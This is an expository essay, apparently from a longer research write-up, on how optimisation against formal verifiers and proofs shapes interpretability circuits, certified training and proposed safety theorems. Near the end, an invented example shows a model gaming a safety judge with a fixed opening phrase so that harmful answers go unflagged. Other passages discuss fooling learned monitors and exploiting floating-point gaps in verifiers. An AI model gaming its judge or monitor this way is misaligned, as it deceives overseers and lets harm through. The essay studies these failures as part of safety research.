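Patching-robustness instead tests the replacement values. The circuit copy receives x, while the intact copy can receive any image z in the region. Extra wiring carries the intact copy's activations into the components outside the circuit. The circuit passes if its score stays within δ of the network's normal score for x, whichever z supplies the replacements. The test resembles causal scrubbing with an adversary who picks the worst swap, except that the verifier covers every swap in the region.

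### Deleting whatever the test allows

The search starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer, removing one component at a time. If the remaining circuit fails the test, the search puts the component back.

This is optimisation against the test. The search tries to make the circuit as small as the test allows, so it removes any component whose absence the test can't detect. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of the search on four small image networks. Each circuit had to explain the network's behaviour on three images, which for the classification tasks came from the same class. The sampled version tested only those three images, and the certified version tested the whole region around each image. The team then used the verifier to check whether the sampled circuits held across those regions.

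| Task | Components in network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Size of certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Runway position (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

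The sampled search took less than a second on average for every task. All the certified circuits necessarily held, because the search enforced the same condition that the team used to evaluate them. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that avoiding failure took only a few more components. However, three images are a very weak sample. Testing thousands of altered images, or searching for damaging ones, would probably have caught many of the failures in much less time than a proof.

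One pair of circuits for a photo of a bird suggests what the sampled search exploits. The certified circuit kept a first-layer filter (a small pattern detector) that the sampled circuit had dropped. In an altered version of the photo, most of the changes were below the bird, and this was the only first-layer filter in either circuit that responded strongly and positively there. It may have helped keep the score steady, though Hadad and colleagues offer this only as an illustration.

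Certified circuits also get larger as the region they are certified over widens. On the digits, increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average certified circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network's 34.

### How the settings decide the circuit

In the patching experiments, the team compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages. Only 33% to 63% of the latter held across the region. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of those for the small photos. On the digits, the certified circuits were also smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for the zero method and 19.2 for the average method.

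These circuits could be smaller because the replacement values came from images almost identical to x, so the activations of components outside each circuit barely changed. If ε were zero, those activations would not change at all, and every circuit would pass, even one with no components.

Something close to this happened in an experiment that combined the two tests. With an empty circuit, every activation comes from the second image z′, so the combined condition reduces to

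|f_G(z′) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ.

This only requires the network's own score to be steady around the image. In one case the score was steady, and the search returned an empty circuit with a certificate that was true but explained nothing. The team left that circuit out of its results.

Someone who wanted small certified circuits could therefore shrink the region for the replacement values or raise the tolerance, δ. In the patching tests on digits, raising δ from 0.25 to 1 reduced the average circuit from 19.4 neurons to 11.4. In the main experiments on the runway network, the team set δ to the network's typical error, so a certified circuit may differ from the network by as much as the network typically differs from the truth.

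The size of a certified circuit also depends on which scores are compared. The main experiments compare only the score for the correct class, so a circuit could match the network's score for "7" and still give "1" a higher score. Requiring all ten scores to stay within 4 of the network's increased the size of the certified digit circuits from 15.8 neurons to 28.1. Requiring only that the correct class keep half its lead over the runner-up reduced it to 12.0. All of these circuits were 100% robust under the criterion used to certify them.

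Replacing activations with zeros can also make components look more relevant than they are. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found this in a language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital. A verifier that uses zeros would certify a circuit containing such neurons without revealing that their signal was nearly constant.

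All the certified networks were small, and verifiers still work poorly on transformers. Each certificate covers only inputs close to a few chosen images. Ten certified circuits for the digit 7, for example, cover only inputs close to ten sets of three 7s, so none of them is a certified account of how the network recognises 7s in general.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers generally prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

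- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A deleted component counts as 0. A circuit passes only if it outputs exactly x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a passing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting some particular component breaks it | All six components |
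| Locally minimal | Deleting any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any one or more components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Here, the search that deletes one component at a time stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} whatever order it follows, although v₁ alone would be enough. It can remove v₆, but removing any one of the other five leaves something uncancelled or loses x₂. The paper gives this set as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but the set is also locally minimal.

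The search would always reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a passing circuit could never make it fail. The toy network violates this condition, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for their combined test if the region for replacement values contains the region for inputs, and if any mixture of activations from different images in the larger region could also arise from a single image there. The second requirement is demanding. It can fail, for example, when two neurons copy the same pixel, because their values are equal on any single image but could differ in a mixture of two.

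Under the same condition, the team can also look for the smallest passing circuit. It finds small groups of components whose removal from the full network makes it stop agreeing with the original. Every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so no passing circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that does. If that set itself passes, it is a smallest possible circuit. On the digits network, the team checked groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier queries per image. Some circuits from the simple search matched this lower limit on size.

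### Two exact circuits with no component in common

The toy network also raises a problem that a better search can't fix. Both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} reproduce its output exactly on every input. The first reads x₂ directly, while the second computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), in which x₁ cancels. Both are subset-minimal, and they share no components. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 pass, and no component belongs to all 16.

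These certificates of agreement are as strong as possible, since the tolerance is zero and the region contains every input. Yet an author could present {v₁} to claim that the network ignores x₁, or {v₂, v₄} to claim that it relies on x₁. Both circuits would have a valid certificate, because agreement shows only that a circuit is sufficient to produce the output.

A rule that picks the smallest circuit would select {v₁}, but it wouldn't show that the network relies on v₁ more than on the others. In the full network, flipping v₂ changes the output just as surely as flipping v₁. In the online post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe similar oddities under the widely used criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit can meet all three while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them, and removing components can turn an incomplete circuit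 into a complete one.

Listing all the rival circuits is rarely possible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of every transformer. It proves that deciding whether such a network has a passing circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for one input, so no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is harder still if the circuit must agree with the network on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out every input on which it might fail. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Counting the passing circuits is also intractable, so someone with one certified circuit generally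 can't find out how many others would have passed.

By contrast, finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why searches that delete one component at a time often find interesting circuits, but ones that contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs. Their results concern the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to analyse, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

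### Rival circuits in language models

The toy network was designed to have redundant parts, but trained language models can have them too. Yavuz gave three small models questions that take two steps. One question, about *The Lion King*, has the answer "Scar", but the model has to identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the first step's answer, which is "Simba" in this example.

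Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On some of the questions where intervening on all 12 changed the model's answer, intervening on either of two subsets with no neurons in common also changed it. This happened on 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for the second and 7 of 8 for the third, and it was more common when the model was less confident in its answer. The result is only a parallel to the XOR example, because a subset that can change the answer under intervention isn't necessarily sufficient to produce it. It does show that finding one effective group is poor evidence that the group is special.

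Rival circuits may be harmless if they are different samples of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits' connections differed between conditions, and also between repeated runs under the same conditions. But circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team's tests can detect separate mechanisms, since they picked up the difference when small transformers were trained to use two different rules.

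Here too, the result depended on how the circuit was tested. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, even those the search didn't select. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own rival circuits, produced by varying the analysis in defensible ways, were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't assume that two valid circuits are versions of one mechanism. They have to test each circuit under the conditions that produced the other.

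A different kind of certificate addresses this instability directly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. Their method repeatedly deletes a random share of the examples, runs any circuit search on the rest, and records how often each component appears. It certifies components that are nearly always in or nearly always out, and makes no decision about the others. If p is the chance of deleting an example and τ the required level of consistency, the guarantee covers

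r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, with a chosen level of statistical confidence. Since τ must be below 1, a guarantee against five edits requires each run to discard more than 87% of the examples on average.

The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is evidence that stability helps remove accidental features of the examples. But the certificate covers only stability. A search that always returned the same ten neurons, regardless of the examples, would be perfectly stable, so all its choices would be certified.

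## Training networks to pass a formal verifier

The circuit searches by Hadad and colleagues left the network unchanged and only chose which components to keep. Training applies more pressure because it adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to improve the score. If the checker is sound, training can't get a false statement certified, but it can change the network that the statement is about. Researchers have trained both the stand-in networks that serve as explanations and the models themselves.

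### Features that change when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested stand-in networks for five open language models. These were sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which imitate the output of one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons. The interpretation of a word is the short list of features that are active when the model reads it. Ladner and Althoff argue that this list should stay much the same when someone rewords the sentence without changing its meaning.

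For each sentence, they picked a word with many meanings and reworded the text before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, a stronger one replaced every content word, and in the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence. They recorded the target word's activations for each wording and found the smallest box (a range for each activation) that contained them all. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20.

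The table gives the overlap between the two lists, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 0.33.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
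| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

These figures show how far the features can change within the box. The features may change less between real sentences, because a box around a few sets of activations also contains combinations that no wording produces.

The same caution applies to the paper's opening example, in which a safety auditor screens requests by reading the stand-in's features. One request asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. The features first suggest cultivating a pathogen, so the auditor refuses. After a synonym swap, they suggest workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. In the experiment behind this, the example swap is "someone" for "somebody", but Ladner and Althoff got the change in features by searching the box for a point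 that suppressed four features related to biology, such as one labelled "mold growth and health implications". At the point they found, all four dropped out of the top eight and features for topics such as professional accountability took their place, though they don't report a sentence that has this effect.

Some of the instability may also come from the model itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful stand-in for the model should reflect such changes.

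### Certifying the gap between model and stand-in

Stable features are a poor target on their own. Ladner and Althoff imagine a stand-in whose built-in constants are so large that the same harmless features are active on every input. Its overlap is always a perfect 1, even if the model is unsafe. They therefore use a verifier to check that the stand-in also matches the model. For an autoencoder S, the condition is

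|hᵢ − S(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation i and every point h in the box.

The verifier compares a transcoder's output with that of the multi-layer perceptron it imitates. A search finds the smallest error bound δ that the verifier can certify, and an attack that looks for large errors gives a lower bound on the true worst-case error.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap for the autoencoder was below 1, which is about as much as rewording can change the activations. The gap was much larger in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

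Loose bounds matter more for some other designs. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only its 32 strongest features. With the strongest rewording, the verifier couldn't determine whether about 131,000 of its 131,072 features would be among those 32. The median certified gap at layer 1 was 1.94, ten times the median error the attacks found. Comparing stand-ins by their certificates would therefore tend to favour designs that are easy to bound, even if they were no more faithful.

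The matching condition excludes the stand-in that always shows the same features, but a stand-in can still meet it without making anything more readable. Any number h equals max(0, h) − max(0, −h), so an autoencoder with two hidden units for each of GPT-2's 768 activations could copy every input exactly, with no gap. Its features would be the raw activations that the stand-in was supposed to make readable. About 768 of them would be active at once, so anyone judging a stand-in has to look at its sparsity as well as its gap.

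### Training the stand-in against the verifier

Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, with the verifier's bounds in the training loss. Reconstruction error had 90% of the weight in the loss, and the other 10% went to a penalty on the size of the set of errors that the bounds allowed across the box. On held-out sentences, this verification-aware training cut the certified gap by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell by 81%, from 74.4 to 13.9, although nothing in the loss rewarded sparsity, so training had not drifted towards the exact copy.

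The lower count could mean that the explanation is tidier, or that the stand-in no longer represents some things. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a faithful stand-in may lack a feature for some unsafe concept. The automatically generated labels for the old features may also not fit the retrained ones.

The gap remaining after training is also large. Its median was about 50, while the box around a typical test sentence extended at most 0.69 from its centre in any activation. A further experiment shows the drawback of the improvement. It let every activation move by the same fixed amount and compared the original autoencoder with two retrained versions, one trained on damaging examples found by attack and one trained on the verifier's bounds. The table gives the median certified gap.

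| Allowed movement | Original | Trained on attacks | Trained on verifier's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Training nearly tripled the certified gap when the activations could barely move, where the gap mostly reflects the stand-in's ordinary errors. The retrained versions did better on larger boxes because their bounds grew more slowly. These figures suggest that the largest errors on ordinary sentences grew considerably, although Ladner and Althoff describe the loss of accuracy on those sentences as slight. Training on attacks did about as well as using the verifier's bounds on the two smaller boxes, so including those bounds clearly helped only on the larger ones.

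Training did little to stabilize the features that an auditor would read. The verifier can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could overtake it within the box. After training, just 2 or 3 of the original top 20 had this guarantee. Ladner and Althoff blame the fragility of GPT-2, which is plausible given how often one synonym changes its prediction. The impossible combinations in the box could also be responsible. Training improved the gap, which was part of the loss, far more than the stability that had motivated the work.

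Each certificate also covers only one layer. The boxes come from activations recorded at that layer, so a rewording allowed by the boxes at an earlier layer may lead to a point outside the next box. Certifying the whole model would require the possible outputs of each block to fit inside the next block's box, and at layer 6 the boxes are currently about five times too small. One remedy Ladner and Althoff suggest is to retrain the model too, so that its activations vary less.

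### A proof's error term as a training penalty

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies similar pressure using compact proofs. The explanation is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers of a model from a single list of features. In principle, a crosscoder can yield a proof about the whole model. If eₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, then

eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

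where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch an error and tₗ is the new error from describing the layer in terms of features. Part of tₗ arises when several features drive the same neuron. The proof works out the effect of the strongest feature and counts the others as error. The researchers turned this error into a training penalty on every feature except the strongest at each neuron.

In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature's average share of the features' total input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, while reconstruction barely worsened. A separate test suggests that the crosscoder had really become simpler. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered when the crosscoder was trained with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% when it was trained without one.

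A heavier penalty raised the reconstruction error by only about 20%, but the full reconstruction in that layer recovered only half as much of the model's performance as it did without the penalty. Reconstruction error, a common measure of a stand-in's quality, badly understated the damage. The penalty did make the explanation simpler, but it produced no certificate because the proof's error terms remained too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

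### Certified training and what it costs

Researchers have much more experience training the models themselves to pass a verifier, mostly with image classifiers. They usually verify robustness, which means that no image within a small distance of a given image gets a different label. One approach, adversarial training, searches within that distance for the most damaging image and trains the network on it. This often makes the network harder to fool, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger search might still find an image that gets a different label.

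Certified training instead uses an upper limit on the loss, usually from interval bounds. We can write this limit as

L_certified = worst loss in the region + slack,

where the slack is the amount by which the bounds overestimate the worst loss. Gradient descent can lower the total by making the network more robust, which reduces the first term, or by making it easier to bound, which reduces the second. Neither change can make a certificate false. A learned monitor, such as a classifier trained to detect bad behaviour, is not sound, so training a model against it can also teach the model to fool it.

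Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the best results currently come from plain intervals, even though these give fairly loose bounds. Training may move the network towards forms that intervals describe well, which would help explain this. The table gives their results for one of the strongest methods, MTL-IBP, which mixes the certified loss with an adversarial one. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the region.

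| Task | Allowed change per pixel, as a share of its range | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30% | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.8% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 3.1% | 55.3% | 34.5% |
| More varied photos (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.4% | 39.8% | 30.5% |

Training networks to pass a verifier reduces ordinary accuracy slightly on digits and severely on photos. Progress on the larger CIFAR-10 region has also stalled. When properly tuned, the original interval method certifies 35.4% of images for that region, with an ordinary accuracy of 51.0%.

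The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of network. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code has been proved correct. A fully connected network trained for robustness reached 89.1% accuracy on pictures of clothing, about usual for its type. On CIFAR-10, a similar network reached 57.7%, roughly 30 percentage points below the most advanced robust models. The paper suggests that such simple networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on photos.

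Certified accuracy at least rules out one trivial solution, which is to give every image the same label. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is perfectly robust, but its certified accuracy is only 10% because only a tenth of the images are cats. Ladner and Althoff needed a faithfulness condition as well as stable features for the same reason.

The training loss doesn't have to be sound. SABR, a leading method, computes bounds over only a smaller box inside the region, around an image found by an attack, so its loss can miss bad cases. The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

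Selection can still inflate reported accuracy. Researchers in this field often tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy were almost always worse. This is regressional Goodhart, because choosing the best settings on the test images had made certified accuracy a poor guide to performance on new images, even though every certificate for a test image was true.

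### Fine-tuning a model until its noise is small

Gross's proposal to fine-tune networks for provability would apply this kind of pressure to mechanistic proofs. In the network that finds the largest number, structureless noise was the obstacle for Gross and colleagues. They calculated one of their bounds on the noise by taking the most that each of four matrices can stretch a vector and multiplying the four values together. The result was 43, about six times the gap in attention score between neighbouring numbers. If fine-tuning halved all four matrices, that bound would fall by a factor of 16, to about 2.7. This is less than half the gap, so the proof could then rule out any serious disturbance from the noise.

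Noise of this sort is the easiest to remove. On AXRP, Gross describes a harder kind, which comes from circuits that do something useful elsewhere in the network. Fine-tuning can't shrink it to zero without damaging those circuits. This noise may be harmless, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the circuits hardly interfere with one another. But confirming this takes a lot of computation, because every pair of directions has to be compared. Gross suggests replacing the random directions with systematically chosen ones, so that a short proof could bound their overlap.

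He says he has found no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs this way, but he expects it to be very difficult. He thinks it might be worthwhile where the stakes are high enough for developers to accept the drawbacks of changing the model they deploy. He would even go beyond fine-tuning by extracting the principles a model uses and having an AI write a new version that follows them and is easier to prove things about.

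### Becoming simpler or just meeting the specification

A model that passes the verifier after fine-tuning may have changed in different ways. In the best case, the noise shrinks and the mechanism stays the same. The explanation then covers more of what the network does, and it should help prove other properties too.

Fine-tuning could also improve only the quantity in the theorem. Suppose it rewards the same network for certified accuracy, with every list equally likely. The network could become less accurate on lists that contain only small numbers, since those lists barely affect the score, and perhaps become easier to bound on all the others. The certificate would still be true, but the network would be worse for anyone who cared about lists of small numbers.

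A higher bound can't distinguish these cases, so researchers could try to prove something the training didn't reward, such as accuracy on small numbers, or run a separate test like the one that removed the weaker crosscoder features. They should also check whether the original mechanism survived. If fine-tuning replaced it, the proof would be useful to a developer who deploys the new network, but an auditor couldn't learn anything from it about the old one.

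Networks can also be designed from the beginning to be easier to explain. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts just before a language model's output, so that each output score is exactly a sum of separate contributions. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, this reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Their model with 8 billion parameters came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

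This is encouraging evidence that some structure can be built in without large drawbacks, but Madsen and colleagues didn't train against a formal verifier. The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed the concepts. It would also hold no matter what the concepts had come to represent.

### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers' guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to limited precision. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that a verifier that ignores this rounding can certify false claims, and that people can exploit this systematically.

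Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that this isn't enough. A verifier may correctly bound the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one, whose rounding depends on the order of additions. That order can vary with the hardware and software, or between runs. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier still bounds only the ideal network. All the verifiers tested in the paper failed on networks that the researchers designed to exploit this difference.

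Those failures were deliberate, so they are not evidence that ordinary training would produce similar ones. An honest developer could probably guard against most rounding errors by requiring a safety margin. The gap is more worrying when the network comes from someone who wants it to pass the verifier and knows how it will run.

One possible solution is to deploy networks that use fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding error easier to limit. Another is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) expresses networks as ordinary C code and gives them to general software verifiers, which can model exact floating-point behaviour. This works in principle, but existing tools can't yet handle the scale of the problem, and half of those tested gave a significant number of wrong verdicts. In response to the benchmark, developers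 have since fixed most of these errors in the leading tools.

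## Choosing the safety property to prove

Fine-tuning may make a network easier to prove things about, but someone still has to decide what to prove. This was easy for the network that finds the largest number, because every list has one right answer. Nobody has a comparable definition of safe behaviour for a large language model. When Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Gross about this problem in 2025, Gross answered that the exact choice of theorem matters less than one might expect.

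### A weak property and a short proof

Gross proposes to prove a very weak proxy for safety and then learn from the proof. Suppose developers want to know that a model M never gives anyone instructions for making a bomb. They could have a second model, J, judge each output, and try to prove that

J(M(x)) = harmless for every input x in X,

where X is a very broad set, such as all sequences of tokens up to a certain length. The theorem needs no formula for harm, because J supplies the verdicts. Gross wouldn't accept those verdicts as a definition of safety, and he says that J doesn't have to be very trustworthy. His argument depends on what people could learn from the proof:

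1. X is far too large for anyone to run both models on every input, so a feasible proof has to be compact.
2. A compact proof can't treat every input separately, so it has to use some regularity in how M produces outputs that J accepts.
3. Someone who reads the proof can therefore find out which parts of M do most to get its outputs past J.
4. Those are hopefully the same parts that matter for real safety.
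5. The reader can then judge whether M passes for a good reason, and the developers can change M if it doesn't.

This is why Gross worries less about Goodharting on the theorem statement when the proof is shorter. A long proof could check a vast number of unrelated cases, many of them specific to J, but a short proof has room for only a few facts about M, and Gross expects these to be the main reasons for M's behaviour. He would even start with a theorem about how well the model predicts its training text.

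Step 4 is the least certain. Gross supports it with the general link between compression and generalisation. A one-line rule that accounts for a million examples is more likely to hold for the next example than a list of a million answers, because someone could write such a list for any data. This is a reason to expect a short explanation to carry over to new inputs, but the proposal needs it to carry over to a new property, from "J accepts the output" to "the output is safe". Those properties could depend on different parts of M. Gross and colleagues didn't test this step in their proofs, because the property they proved, accuracy, was also the one they cared about.

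### What a proof about printing rules out

Gross also argues that a proof of a trivial property can rule out serious failures, even if the proof isn't short. His example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Unwanted printing is only a nuisance, but an attacker who can run arbitrary code through the browser, which is one of the worst security failures, can also make it print. A proof that the browser never prints without a click therefore also rules out arbitrary code execution.

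*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains how a finite proof can cover an unlimited number of web pages. The usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step, and rules out the forbidden event. For the browser, the invariant might be that only the code for handling a click can start the printer. Proving that every step preserves this invariant requires ruling out every flaw that would let a web page take control of the browser, so the modest theorem takes a lot of work to prove and reveals a lot.

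The theorem has to rule out unwanted printing entirely. If it establishes only that unwanted printing is very rare, an attacker can search for the rare page that causes it.

The analogy works for a language model only if every dangerous model would produce at least one output that J flags. Someone who controls a browser can print, but a dangerous model may never produce a flagged output, especially if its training rewarded outputs that J doesn't flag. J can also be wrong about harm, whereas a program can define printing exactly. The analogy fits better when the theorem concerns a definite action, such as a model sending an email without approval.

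### Filan's objections

Filan didn't see how the proposal would help with what he considers the hardest problems in AI safety. One is that outputs can look good without being good, and J can only judge how they look. Gross replied that people who understand what makes an output look good have more ways to deal with this problem. A short proof might show whether M's outputs pass because they are good or because M is manipulating whoever judges them.

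Filan also worried about a catastrophic output on some future input that is hard to find. A theorem about averages offers little protection against this. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible inputs of five tokens. A proof that J accepts the output on 99.9999% of them still allows a billion failures. If only one sequence in a million is a meaningful request, M could fail on all the meaningful ones without violating the theorem.

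Gross answers that developers can give more weight to dangerous inputs, as with the proofs about small networks, or require that the network not fail on any input, though the bounds might then be much looser.

Their last disagreement was about very capable systems. Gross said he isn't much worried about the difference between looking good and being good unless a lot of optimisation went into making something look good. He thought a compact proof would help people judge how much did. Filan objected that an AI which solves problems people can't solve must be thinking very hard, so even the best explanation of its behaviour would involve a lot of optimisation. Gross replied that a compact proof about such a system would require a far better general understanding of optimisers than anyone has now. A loop that tries a billion plans takes only a few lines to write, but the proof has to compress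 the record of running it, which is enormous.

This answer makes the proof more valuable and harder to get. Filan said it left him "way more pessimistic", and Gross agreed that his pessimism was warranted.

### A model that exploits the judge

An invented example shows where the argument succeeds and where it fails. Suppose J gives each answer a harm score and flags any score above zero. J adds between 0 and 8 points for an answer's content, but subtracts 10 if the answer begins "For safety training", because answers with that opening were nearly always harmless in J's training data. M's training penalised it for flagged answers, and it now begins every answer this way. M scores this opening 30 points above any alternative, and no input can change that difference by more than 12.

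The proof that J never flags M has two steps:

- The opening always leads by at least 30 − 12 = 18 points, so M always uses it.
- J's harm score is therefore at most 8 − 10 = −2, so J never flags the answer.

The theorem is true for every input, even if M gives bomb-making instructions to anyone who asks.

In one respect, this supports Gross. Testing M on a million prompts would show only a perfect record, while the proof shows how M achieves it. The proof doesn't mention the request or anything in the answer after the opening words, so anyone who understands it can see that it has nothing to do with whether the answers are safe.

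However, suppose another model, M′, refuses every dangerous request but also begins every answer with "For safety training". The same proof works for M′. A proof based on its refusals would be far longer, because it would have to explain how M′ recognises dangerous requests. A search for the shortest proof would therefore find the one based on the opening words for both models and miss the mechanism that makes M′ safe. Step 4 fails here even though the proof could hardly be shorter. If developers chose between models by the length of their proofs, they would also tend to favour models that exploit J, because exploiting a flaw in a judge can be much simpler than behaving well.

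The developers could delete the opening words before passing the answer to J, then try to prove the theorem again. M would fail, while M′ might pass because of its refusals. But if they retrained M against the repaired judge, M might learn to exploit another flaw, and a person would again have to recognise it in the proof.

### What the reader has to understand

The flaw in the example is obvious because the proof is in English. A real proof would probably state that one quantity in M stays above 18 for every input, and that unit 9 in J stays below −2 whenever token 4,051 comes first. A reader who can check the arithmetic would learn that J never flags M, and that only a few parts of the two models are needed to show it. The reader would also need to know what token 4,051 and unit 9 represent to learn that M is exploiting J.

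Even a readable mechanism can be ambiguous. If the opening were "Please check this with a doctor", a reader would need to know whether the warning makes the answer safer or J only associates those words with harmless answers, but the proof would be the same in both cases.

Filan suggested he might read such a proof and still feel unenlightened. Gross called this a problem of translating between the languages of mathematics and the brain. A compact proof would at least establish that a short explanation exists. To make the proof easier to read, Gross suggested separating the description of an idealised model from the proof that the real one matches it, and producing explanations at several levels of detail. He hoped no deep obstacle would remain once an explanation was short enough for a person to hold in mind. The proofs about small networks are weak evidence for this, because the researchers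 had worked out how the networks behaved before writing the proofs.

Gross also mentions that an automated process could do the translation. If an AI system did it and was rewarded when people found the result convincing, human approval would again be the target.

### Guarantees that nobody has to read

Guaranteed safe AI, a family of research programmes, also relies on proofs about safety, but it has no reader to catch a bad theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People don't need to understand the system or the proof, only the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred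 lines long.

The specification then has to cover what Gross leaves to the reader. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it may need to be highly accurate because of Goodhart's law, especially for a system that is good at planning. They rank specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Gross's judge would be about level 2, where a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language.

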